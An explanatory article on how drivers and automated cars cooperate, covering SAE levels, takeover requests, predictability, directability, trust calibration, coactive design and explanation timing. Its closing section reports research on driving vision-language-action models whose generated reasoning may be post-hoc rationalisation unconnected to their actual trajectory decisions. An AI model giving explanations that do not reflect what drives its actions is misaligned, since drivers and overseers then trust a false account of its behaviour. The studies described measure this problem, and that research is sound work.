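# How drivers and automated vehicles work as a team: mutual predictability, directability, shared situation awareness and calibrated trust

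## What it means for a driver and a vehicle to work as a team

Human-machine teaming is the study of how people and automated systems carry out a task together. On the road, it concerns cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves in some conditions but need a person in others. Much of the thinking comes from aviation, medicine and military command, where researchers noticed that automation rarely removes the human's job but changes it, sometimes making it harder. Researchers who study cars hold that a driver and a vehicle can share the driving only if they meet four conditions: each can predict what the other will do, the driver can redirect the vehicle, the two have compatible understandings of the traffic around them, and the driver trusts the automation about as much as it deserves.

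### Who does what: the SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards for the car industry, publishes the usual scale of driving automation in J3016. The scale sorts systems by who performs the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and watching for hazards.

| Level | What the automation does | What the human must do |
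|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 (driver assistance) | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and step in unprompted |
| 3 (conditional) | Performs the whole task in set conditions | Stay available and take over when asked |
| 4 (high) | Performs the whole task in set conditions, with no driver as fallback | Nothing, within those conditions |
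| 5 (full) | Performs the whole task everywhere | Nothing |

The big change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Level 2 and Level 3. *From Car-Driver-Handovers to Cooperative Interfaces* (Walch, Mühl and colleagues, 2017) explains that up to Level 2 the driver has to monitor the surroundings and serve as the fallback. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire task, at least for a while. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves out of its scale any system that only warns the driver, because a warning does not change the driver's role. A Level 3 system needs a person to respond when it reaches its limits, whereas a Level 4 system has to cope even if nobody responds. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer wording on this distinction among the chief changes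 of that year's revision.

A car's level of automation is hard to guess from how it behaves. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is opening an early access programme for its MB.Drive Assist Pro in selected Californian cities in December 2026. The system drives from point to point, so a passenger could easily mistake it for Level 4. But Mercedes-Benz offers it as driver assistance, so the driver must still watch the road.

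The levels only allocate duties, so they also leave out how well the driver can predict what the car will do, which matters a great deal for teamwork. One Level 2 car may make its next manoeuvre obvious to the driver while another gives no hint of it.

### Takeover requests and silent failures

Every system below Level 5 eventually encounters a situation it cannot handle. If the software detects the problem, the vehicle can issue a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. The signal may be a sound, a light, a spoken message or a vibrating seat, and the driver then has a limited time to respond before the automation reaches its limits. In simulator studies, most drivers take over in under ten seconds, though how well they drive afterwards varies.

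In a silent failure, the automation keeps driving but makes an error without warning the driver. Suppose a lane-keeping system follows an old line of paint towards a barrier. The software still registers the car as in its lane, so no alarm sounds and the display doesn't change. Only a person who is watching the road and knows where the car should be going can catch the error, which is why Level 2 requires constant supervision. Responding promptly to many takeover requests gives a driver no practice at catching silent failures, and may even teach the driver to expect a warning.

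An aircraft autopilot can compensate for ice building up on one wing without showing the crew that anything is wrong. The crew finds out when the autopilot nears the limit of the corrections it can make, and takes over an aircraft that is already hard to handle.

### Why supervising is harder than it looks

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the difficult part. They also give the operator the new duty of monitoring, which people do badly because their attention fades within about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator's manual skill declines without practice, but taking over when something has gone wrong requires more skill than usual. Better automation makes these takeovers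 rarer, which leaves the operator less prepared for them.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave a related account of the out-of-the-loop performance problem in 1995. When automation takes people out of the control loop, they lose skill and situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding them and projecting what they will do next. A driver who looks up from a phone may see a lorry at once but still need a few seconds to work out that it is about to change lanes. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, note that impaired awareness can lead to late and incorrect responses even when drivers have enough warning time. They also point to interviews with airline pilots, who supervise automation as part of their job and have to train for it frequently, which ordinary drivers do not.

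Full automation at Level 5 would remove the difficulty, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that the difficulty will grow as automation improves towards that level. Johnson and Vera (2019) similarly conclude that intelligent systems in general need more collaborative skills as they become more intelligent.

### The idea of a team player

A more alert driver is only part of the remedy if the problem lies in how the person and the automation fit together. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many human-machine systems work at all only because the people in them are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate poorly, yet investigators tend to blame "human error" when the two perform badly together. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means that users can see what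 the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that users can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to intervene.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which David Woods also co-wrote, presented a fuller theory two years later. It extends Herbert Clark's analysis of what two people have to do to keep up a conversation to relay races, football coaching and driving in traffic. It defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by parties who coordinate with each other. The parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend on what the other does, so two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms don't qualify. By this test, a supervised Level 2 drive is a joint activity, but a Level 4 ride with a sleeping passenger mostly isn't.

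Joint activity rests on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take part and to do the work of coordinating. They illustrate it with a convoy of two cars. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone, without darting through gaps or taking a complicated short cut. If either wants to drop out, they have to tell the other. If Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed to lead him, he may think she is lost when she turns down side streets, and stop following her.

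The compact helps distinguish the two kinds of breakdown in a car. The automation can issue a takeover request, which notifies the driver that it is about to leave the joint activity, or it can fail silently, which breaks the compact because the driver gets no notice.

The compact comes with three further requirements (elsewhere in 2004, the group counted all four as requirements). The parties must be able to predict each other's actions with reasonable accuracy, including how long an action will take and how difficult it will be. They must be able to redirect each other as conditions change. They also need common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. With common ground, a relay runner can shout "stick" and the next runner will put a hand back for the baton without further explanation.

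Klein and colleagues argue that common ground is a process of testing and repairing mutual understanding, and that having the same information is not enough. They divide it into what the parties knew beforehand, what has happened in the activity so far, and the current situation. For a driver, these might be what they read about the system in the manual, their memory of it performing poorly at the last roadworks, and whether it is switched on now. A driver can be well informed about two of these and still be badly wrong about the third.

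### From the 2004 list to the 2017 list

Walch and colleagues, computer scientists and psychologists at Ulm University, adapted this work to cars. They drew on Christoffersen and Woods as well as Klein's group, and proposed four requirements of their own.

| Klein and colleagues, 2004 | Walch and colleagues, 2017 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | No separate entry | Survives only as a shared intention, mentioned under situation representation |
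| Mutual predictability | Mutual predictability | Kept, with driver monitoring as a core feature |
| Mutual directability | Directability | More weight on the driver directing the machine |
| Common ground | Shared situation representation | Recast in terms of situation awareness |
| No separate entry | Calibrated trust in automation | Added |

Neither column lists observability separately. It falls under predictability because a driver predicts the vehicle's next action largely by seeing its current state and plans.

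Walch and colleagues define directability as something each party can do to the other, but they give most of their attention to the driver's influence over the vehicle. They conclude that machines should be easy for the human to direct. Later in the chapter, they also praise a display that overlays a green path around an accident on the driver's view of the road, and they count it as directability because the system guides the driver.

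The concept of common ground has become narrower and easier to measure. The 2017 version covers the traffic situation, the state of the task, and each partner's status, goals and plans. The driver's and vehicle's representations of these will never be identical, because eyes and brains work differently from radar and software. Walch and colleagues see this difference as an advantage, since one partner may have detected what the other missed, provided the relevant information is shared.

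Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do in the conditions at hand, is the main addition to the account Klein and colleagues gave in 2004. Drivers who trust a system too much use it beyond its abilities, and those who trust it too little leave it off when it would have helped. Klein and colleagues did write that each party must be reasonably confident that the others will do their share. Between people, the compact supports that confidence. A car cannot promise to do its share, so the driver has to judge it by its behaviour, its displays and the manufacturer's claims. Calibrated trust seems to be what remains of the compact when one party is a machine.

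### The case against all-or-nothing handovers

Along with their 2017 list, Walch and colleagues argued that handing all control back to the driver is a poor solution when automation reaches its limit. Most research at the time assumed that the driver should take over completely. They reviewed those studies and accepted that such handovers are feasible, but cautioned that the evidence came from simulators.

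Their main reason is that automation often hands over control in the situations where a driver most needs support. A full handover takes away all the vehicle's abilities at that moment, including those that still work. A car that cannot interpret a police officer's gestures, for example, can still hold its lane and keep its distance. The driver is also likely to be out of the loop when receiving control, and the handovers under study gave drivers no way to refuse or negotiate a request. Sometimes a simple answer from the driver would have resolved the problem. The full transfer is then an annoyance, and drivers may trust the system less if they interpret it as a failure.

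Walch and Weber (2018), in *Cooperate Rather Than Hand Over*, give examples of the alternative, in which the driver contributes judgement or eyesight without touching the wheel. In one, an automated car on a rural road comes up behind a stationary vehicle and cannot determine whether it is badly parked or has been in an accident whose victims need help. The car lets the driver choose between stopping, overtaking and taking a detour, then carries out the choice itself. In another, a slow vehicle ahead blocks the car's sensors, and the driver, who has a better view, approves the overtaking manoeuvre.

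Evidence that a driver and vehicle work better as a team includes a 2008 experiment by Biester, cited by Walch and colleagues, in which drivers had to overtake a truck on a motorway. Situation awareness and trust were higher when driver and system conferred about the traffic and the manoeuvre than in a mode that switched between manual and automatic control. But a hidden experimenter played the part of the system, so the result supports conferring with a competent partner without showing whether a car can be one. A later review, *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving*, found that research had still mostly tested specific scenarios and implementations.

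The argument also has a gap, as Walch and Weber acknowledge, because a driver who lacks the awareness to take the wheel may also lack the awareness to approve an overtaking manoeuvre. They propose that the vehicle assess the driver's state and ask for help only when the assessment leaves no doubt that the driver can give it, which is a demanding condition. Their examples also tend to involve situations where the car can slow down or wait for an answer. There is no time to consult the driver when an obstacle is two seconds ahead, and in a silent failure the vehicle does not detect the problem, so it cannot ask for help.

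Walch, Colley and Weber use "cooperation" fairly narrowly, to mean a brief exchange about a manoeuvre or a route, with no change of mode. They separate it from control shifts, in which authority passes from one party to the other, and from shared control, in which both act on the vehicle continuously, for instance through forces on the same steering wheel. Other researchers treat shared control as one kind of cooperation. The distinction matters in practice because shared control requires a driver who stays in the loop throughout, while a brief exchange is meant for a driver who has been out of it.

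### The objection that a car is not a teammate

Some researchers reject the word "team" for people and machines. Unlike a teammate, a car does not make commitments, put its own goals second or answer for what it did. The textbook chapter *Automation* recounts a debate about software agents in which one side argued that people should not confuse human capabilities and responsibilities with those of machines.

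In a car such confusion could be dangerous, because a system's name affects how far people rely on it, and "teammate" implies at least as much capability as "autopilot". After the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, Victoria Banks and colleagues argued that the name Autopilot was inaccurate and led to inappropriate trust. According to Walch, Colley and Weber, Banks and her colleagues attributed the crash to the designers' error rather than the driver's.

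The researchers who brought the Basic Compact into the discussion of automation conceded much of this in 2004. They wrote that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of agreement that people make with each other. At most, they expected that machines might one day join a team as a small child or a novice does, taking things literally, anticipating badly and missing nuances. They were judging the software of the time, but how capable a machine is and what it would need in order to commit itself to anything are separate questions.

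The conditions still work as design standards whether or not the vehicle is anything like a person. An engineer can test whether drivers correctly predict the car's next manoeuvre, whether they can change it in time, and whether they rely on the system more in situations it handles well. None of these tests requires the car to have intentions. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, write of "mutual understanding" between two agents, but their subject is the design of displays and controls. Even the two speakers in the debate over software agents agreed that users should be able to manipulate the agents directly, which is close to what Christoffersen and Woods meant by directability.

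This reply seems right but incomplete, and it helps that the 2017 list has no separate entry for the compact, the one item a machine cannot fulfil. But the compact obliged each party to give notice before dropping out and to repair misunderstandings when they came to light. In a car, engineers have to build in those functions, and they can program a warning only for failures the software can detect. A driver at Level 2 has to notice all other failures unaided.

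## Working out what each side must see, foresee and control

Before engineers can build "mutual predictability" into a vehicle, someone has to work out what the driver needs to see in a given situation, what each side has to expect of the other, and which controls have to change the vehicle's plan. Coactive Design, a method from robotics, offers a procedure for this. Its developers include Paul Feltovich and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who also helped write the 2004 account of joint activity. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) complain in *Coactive Design* that models of teamwork tend to be lists of good characteristics, which engineers struggle to turn into software and displays.

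The method centres on interdependence, the relationships through which parties in a joint activity make up for each other's limits or improve on each other's work. Interdependence is hard when one party cannot do its part without the other, and soft when the help is optional, as when a passenger mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft interdependence distinguishes great teams from good ones.

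### The analysis, step by step

The analyst splits the task into subtasks, as in conventional task analysis, and lists the capacities each one needs. A capacity may be knowledge, a skill, an ability or a resource, such as seeing an obstacle or having time to react to it. The analyst then names one party as the performer of each subtask and the other as its supporter, and repeats this with the roles swapped. The analyst colours every cell in the resulting table, and the meaning of a colour depends on whether the party is performing or supporting.

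| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it alone, but not with full reliability | Help could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Help is necessary |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours are read in pairs. An orange performer with an orange supporter marks a hard interdependence, and a yellow pair marks an opportunity to catch errors. If the supporter is red, the performer has no help.

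For each of these relationships they choose to support, the designers work out who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and how one party can direct the other. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile robot that Fong described in 2001. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not reliably judge whether an obstacle was passable, which a person could often tell from a picture. The person therefore had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to request help before going on (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a photograph and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

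Choosing the mechanism is a separate and more creative step. Johnson and colleagues judge a mechanism mainly by whether it is sufficient, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. The designers then check how each new mechanism affects the rest of the table, since it can create new needs. For example, a guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

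### A delivery van and a solid line

Suppose a Level 2 car has stopped behind a delivery van on a two-lane road. It can only pass by crossing a solid centre line, which the software is not allowed to do without the driver's approval. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Subtask (capacity) | Vehicle performs | Driver supports | Driver performs | Vehicle supports | Needed if the vehicle performs |
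|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a parked van from a queue (interpretation) | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Red | **Display:** what the car takes the van to be |
| Decide to cross the line (judgement, authority) | Orange | Orange | Green | Green | **Control:** approve or refuse |
| Check the oncoming lane (sight, estimating speed) | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | **Prediction:** when the car will pull out, and along what path |
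| Steer round the van (vehicle control) | Green | Red | Green | Green | Nothing from the driver |
| Brake for someone stepping out (fast reaction) | Yellow | Red | Yellow | Yellow | Better braking or a lower speed |

The need for control comes from the orange pair. The car can work out a path but has no authority to follow it, so the driver needs a way to approve or refuse it, much as in the cooperative overtaking that Walch and Weber proposed. The driver also has to see the proposed path to judge it, and to know that the car will not move until they answer. The path-planning software must be able to accept that answer. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues stress this reciprocity in an earlier paper, also titled *Coactive Design*: a person can help with navigation only if the navigation algorithm allows for outside guidance.

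The yellow pair in the third row produces the prediction. The van may block a sensor while the driver can see past it, so having the driver also check the oncoming lane could catch a mistake. The driver can look at the right moment only if the car signals it in advance. This also creates a new dependency of the guide-dog kind, because the design now relies on the driver watching the road. The vehicle needs a way to check this, perhaps a camera that tracks gaze.

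In the bottom row, the vehicle is imperfect and the driver cannot react fast enough to help. The engineers have to improve the braking or have the car drive slowly past the van to give everyone more time, because no display will fix the problem.

The two columns with the driver as performer apply if the driver takes the wheel instead. The vehicle can still measure the speed of oncoming cars and brake for a pedestrian, so these cells lead to a driver warning and an automatic braking function.

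### Why not give each job to whoever does it better?

The older approach, function allocation, assigns every function to a human or a machine according to their strengths. Its best-known tool is the Fitts list, a catalogue of what people and machines each do better. In the van example, an engineer using this approach would look only at the two performer columns. The engineer would assign recognising the parked van to the driver and might assign steering to the car, but would not work out how the driver's judgement would inform the steering.

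Johnson and colleagues quote an old remark from organisation theory, by March, Simon and Guetzkow, that taking the assignment problem literally makes problems of coordination disappear. Later systems reassign functions during operation as workload or conditions change. This helps when the better performer varies from moment to moment, but the designer still has to predict how each switch will affect everything that depends on it. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) similarly criticises the established taxonomy of automated vehicles as a binary allocation between driver and car. This description fits the SAE levels, though their purpose is to classify systems, and designers don't have to base an interface on them.

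In practice, interdependence analysis can become a way of allocating tasks again. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) acknowledges that the method in a sense follows the Fitts list. Its version scores green, yellow, orange and red as 3, 2, 1 and 0 and totals the scores for each team member. In the van table, the driver would score 13 as performer and the vehicle 10. Someone who read only the totals might assign the whole manoeuvre to the driver, even though the vehicle's weakest cell needs only an informed yes or no.

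### Where engineers have used it

The best-documented test of the method was the Virtual Robotics Challenge, held in 2013 by the US defence research agency DARPA. Competitors remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose to a spigot, and get into a car and drive it along a road with obstacles. Twenty-six teams qualified, and each attempted five versions of every task. The organisers limited bandwidth to encourage autonomy and delayed communication by at least half a second. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which included some of the method's developers, scored 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39.

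The team first tried to automate grasping the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. The robot could not check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it, so attempts kept failing. The engineers then played the sequence one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. The operator could now see an error coming but could only abort and start again. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition's five hose runs, eight of the fifty scripts failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight.

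Similarly, in one of the driving runs, the simulated car left the road on a sharp bend. The automatic routine for selecting reverse then failed because the jolt had shifted the robot in its seat. The operator could see what was wrong and engaged reverse another way.

The approach also worked on physical robots. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team placed first or second in each of the competition's three phases. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared the teams' interaction methods with their results and found that balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's was one of the features associated with better performance.

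It is hard to tell how much the table itself helped, because no team built the same robot without it and IHMC also put a great deal of work into a reliable walking algorithm. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the third-placed team in the finals used a similar mix of human and robot control. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have devised their interface features without the method. The results are decent evidence for designing around joint work but weaker evidence for using this method to do it.

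Later uses have mostly stayed in robotics. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) uses the colours to find the weak links between a humanoid robot and its operator when the robot opens a door. *Generalized Behavior Framework for Mobile Robots Teaming With Humans in Harsh Environments* builds the analysis into the robot's software, which scores the possible ways to assign each hazardous subtask.

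There seems to be no published interdependence analysis of a driver and an ordinary road car. The closest study is of remote operation, *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). Nine experts assigned actions to an automated vehicle or its remote operator, then chose what the operator's screen should show at each stage. They worked from actions to information needs, much as in an interdependence analysis, but without the colour ratings.

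### Asking the people who do the job

A table includes only the subtasks and difficulties that its authors think of. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) starts from interviews instead. The guide comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It includes general requirements drawn from published research. To adapt these to their own system, developers interview experienced operators, sort the notes by theme, and write specific requirements.

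The guide has ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability, common ground and calibrated trust. It recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, for about 90 minutes each. The first half hour covers the interviewee's work and the proposed automation, and the remaining hour covers concrete incidents. To learn about observability, the interviewer might ask about a time when the operator was confused about what a system was doing, and to learn about trust, when the system typically gives unreliable information. McDermott and colleagues advise interviewers to keep pressing for specific examples.

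In the delivery van example, an interviewee might recall a courier waving them past just as a cyclist came the other way. That would add a subtask to the table, interpreting the courier's gesture, and a reason not to rely on the gesture. Interviews can also reveal what makes people trust or distrust a system, which the colour ratings don't cover. The two methods work well together, with interviews to find the problems and the table to work out who can help with each.

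However, the guide fits pilots and military planners better than motorists. Pilots and planners are trained for a defined job, while car buyers range from experts to newly licensed drivers. A manufacturer that interviewed only its test drivers would learn little about how an inattentive customer uses the system.

### Ratings are judgements, and a full table is not a safety case

Each colour in an interdependence table is a judgement. If an engineer changes "driver supports" from red to yellow in the braking row, the table now counts the driver as a safeguard against a pedestrian collision, even though drivers react no faster than before. In its guidance on safety assurance, the University of York asks whether one can reasonably expect the average driver to stay vigilant while Tesla's Autopilot does most of the driving, and whether research on human performance supports that assumption. An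 analyst could ask the same two questions about every yellow and orange cell in the driver's columns.

Alternatively, researchers can compute interdependence from what the parties do. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines it as a pair of actions by different agents in which the first brings about conditions that the second requires. In symbols, add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*), where add(*a*) is what action *a* makes true and pre(*b*) is what must be true before action *b*. When the driver presses "approve", "crossing approved" becomes true, and the car needs that before it can pull out. Researchers can count such pairs in a recording without asking anyone's opinion. But a driver who watches the oncoming lane and sees no reason to intervene may leave no action to count, and this kind of watching is much of what a supervising driver contributes.

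Ratings also go out of date. The 2025 survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* criticises existing studies of interdependence for relying on static task boundaries and often overlooking the safety of machine learning. A software update can change how well a car recognises parked vans, and rain can do so within minutes. Johnson and colleagues expect the table to change as the design does, but it still describes one set of conditions at a time.

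Two yellow cells do not add up to a green one. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Benefits were more likely when people could rely on the AI appropriately. A driver who assumes that the car has checked the oncoming lane may look less carefully than a driver with no help.

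The table also contains no estimate of how often an error will occur or how serious its consequences will be. It is easy to leave out silent failures too. If worn paint leads the software to read the solid line as a broken one, the car may pull out without requesting approval. Johnson and colleagues leave conventional human-factors and performance testing until after their method has produced a design that is acceptable in terms of interdependence. In the van example, that would mean testing ordinary drivers in the car behind the van and including trials in which the car is wrong.

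## Mutual predictability between driver and vehicle

Before the car in the delivery van example pulls out, the driver needs to know when it will move and along what path, and the car needs some evidence that the driver is watching the oncoming lane. Mutual predictability covers both needs. Drivers learn to predict a vehicle's behavior from experience, displays, spoken messages and the way it moves. The vehicle has to predict the driver's behavior from cameras and other sensors, which detect only outward signs of attention.

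### Mental models and mode confusion

A mental model is a person's idea of how something behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. A driver's model of a lane-keeping system can be crude and still useful. A driver who knows only that the system follows painted lines can expect trouble where roadworks have left two sets. Drivers build their models from the manual, the advertising, the system's name and their own experience. Since the system works on most journeys, they learn a lot from experience about how it behaves in ordinary conditions but very little about its limits.

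Mode confusion occurs when a system is in one mode and its user believes it is in another. For example, a car may have separate functions for steering and speed, and the steering function may switch off where the lane lines have faded. The speed function stays on, so the car still keeps its distance from the traffic ahead and feels the same on a straight road. A driver who missed the change of icon on the dashboard only discovers that the steering function is off when the car doesn't steer around the next bend.

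Automation surprise occurs when a system does something its user didn't expect, even if it is working as designed. For example, a driver sets adaptive cruise control to 120 km/h, follows a lorry at 85 for ten minutes, then takes an exit. With no lorry ahead, the car speeds up towards 120 on the slip road, which surprises the driver, who has got used to 85.

In the 1980s, the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener reported that pilots of highly automated airliners kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

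### What the vehicle should reveal

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which covers much the same questions. An agent here is software or a robot that makes some decisions by itself. The model sorts the information an agent should reveal into three levels, corresponding to perceiving a situation, understanding it and predicting how it will develop. The messages in the right-hand column below are invented.

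| Level | What the agent reveals | The car behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | "Waiting to pass a stationary van" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | "Van appears parked. Crossing the solid line needs your approval" |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects, and how uncertain they are | "Passing will take eight seconds" |

Most of the evidence comes from military simulations, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews. In one experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried their squad's supplies. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display covered all three levels, and they reported no extra workload. In another, software recommended plans, some of them wrong, for a group of unmanned vehicles. Participants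 were best at accepting the good plans and rejecting the bad ones when they had all three levels of information. In a replication, participants again made the best decisions with the most information, but they took longer to make them, which is a bigger problem in traffic than in planning.

More detail can also worsen performance. In a third set of experiments, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software called RoboLeader suggested route changes. When the software gave no reason for a suggestion, participants tended to accept it uncritically. A short reason such as "dense fog ahead" made them less complacent and improved their choices. But when the message also gave the age of the information ("dense fog ahead, 1 hour"), they were about as complacent as when given no reason, and they performed worse while reporting more trust. According to the review, this happened because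 participants found the time ambiguous.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes and could compare them without help. The software's reasons did little good, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency. Drivers with a clear view of the road may likewise gain little from a message about something they can already see.

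In the 2018 version of the model, the person also reveals their goals, reasoning and expectations to the agent. The review suggests adding a chat box for people who plan missions at a desk. A driver in traffic cannot type out reasons, so a car has to infer most of them.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Drivers also learn about a vehicle's plans from how it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion, which matches what observers expect once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets observers who do not know the goal work it out early. Their experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict.

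The mathematics assumes that people expect efficient movement. Let *C*(ξ) be the cost of a trajectory ξ, for example its length. The most predictable trajectory is the cheapest one, which Dragan and colleagues express as a score:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*(ξ))

For legibility, the observer reasons backwards from the movement so far. Suppose the robot started at *S* and has reached *Q*. The probability that it is heading for goal *G* is then

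P(*G* | ξ from *S* to *Q*) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(*V*(*S*, *G*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*))

where P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and *V* is the cost of the cheapest route between two points. A goal therefore becomes more probable the more the movement has reduced the cost of reaching it. The cost of the path already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole movement, which lasts for time *T*:

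Legibility(ξ) = ∫₀ᵀ P(*G*\* | ξ up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the start, because an early clue is worth more than a late one.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two adjacent targets. A straight path is efficient but ambiguous. If the robot curves away from that path early, its motion is less efficient, but an observer can tell sooner which target it is reaching for.

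A car choosing between two neighbouring parking spaces faces the same trade-off. Suppose both spaces seem equally likely and each is 10 units away. If the car drives down the middle until each is 6 units away, an observer still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If it swings left early, the left space might be 6 units away and the right space 7. The odds in favour of the left space are then *e* to 1, or about 73%. A passenger who already knew which space the car would take might wonder why it was swinging out.

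Exaggerating a robot's motion helps observers only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) capped how far the robot could depart from the expected path. Up to the cap, novice observers read the robot's goal better as the motion became more exaggerated. Beyond it, they found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made collaboration more fluent when people and a robot did a physical task together.

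How much of this carries over to roads is uncertain. A car can brake early and gently for a pedestrian, or move towards one side of its lane before a turn, but lane width and traffic leave little room for more exaggerated movements. Dragan and Srinivasa also acknowledge that generating such motion in real time is still difficult in complex situations. A person in the driver's seat usually knows the destination but not the next manoeuvre, so legibility is probably most useful just before the car changes lane or pulls out, and predictability the rest of the time.

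*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to robots that share control with a user. The robot's motion shows what the software has inferred about the user's goal, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident the software is. In a car, this could expose a misunderstanding early. If the software has mistaken a driver's drift towards an exit for overtaking, a slight movement the wrong way gives the driver a chance to correct the software.

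### Explaining what the car does and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken explanations in a driving simulator with automatic braking. The messages came just before the car acted. Some described the action ("The car is braking"), some gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some did both. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this type of message. The combined message led to the safest driving, but drivers felt more negative about it.

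One plausible explanation is that drivers can already feel the car braking, whereas a message about an obstacle gives them new information they can act on. A manufacturer that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would have rejected the combined message, even though it was the safest.

Later experiments looked at timing. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations promoted trust only when the car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, tested timing and content together. Their 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a puzzle game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. Each drove under four conditions:

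- **Beep only:** a beep 15 seconds before the roadworks asked the driver to take over.
- **Advance notice:** a spoken message 15 seconds before the beep told the driver to watch the road.
- **Explanation:** straight after the beep, a message described the hazard, such as a car ahead that kept changing lanes.
- **Both:** the notice and the explanation came together, 15 seconds before the beep.

Thirteen people ranked the combination first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. The explanation after the beep was unpopular too. One participant knew from the beep to take over, then forgot because the explanation was distracting. Even when the explanation came early, eight people complained that the combined message took too long or contained too much information.

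These findings mostly concern what people like. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions, and the pandemic had reduced the sample below the planned 48. Wiehr and colleagues also concede that a car cannot realistically foresee another driver's erratic behaviour 30 seconds ahead. Still, the complaints fit the RoboLeader results, and together they support giving short explanations before the driver has to act.

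### Whether driving models act for the reasons they give

In those experiments, people wrote the explanations in advance and made sure they fitted the scene, but some newer driving software generates its own. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces text about the scene and what to do, then a trajectory. The text can look just like the second level of Chen's model. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns of post-hoc rationalisation, in which coherent reasoning has no causal link to the driving decision.

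Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the text that four models generated affected their trajectories. They kept the images the same, edited the text, and measured how far the trajectory moved. One edit rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Another deleted the text. Any change of wording can shift the trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when the model received blank camera images.

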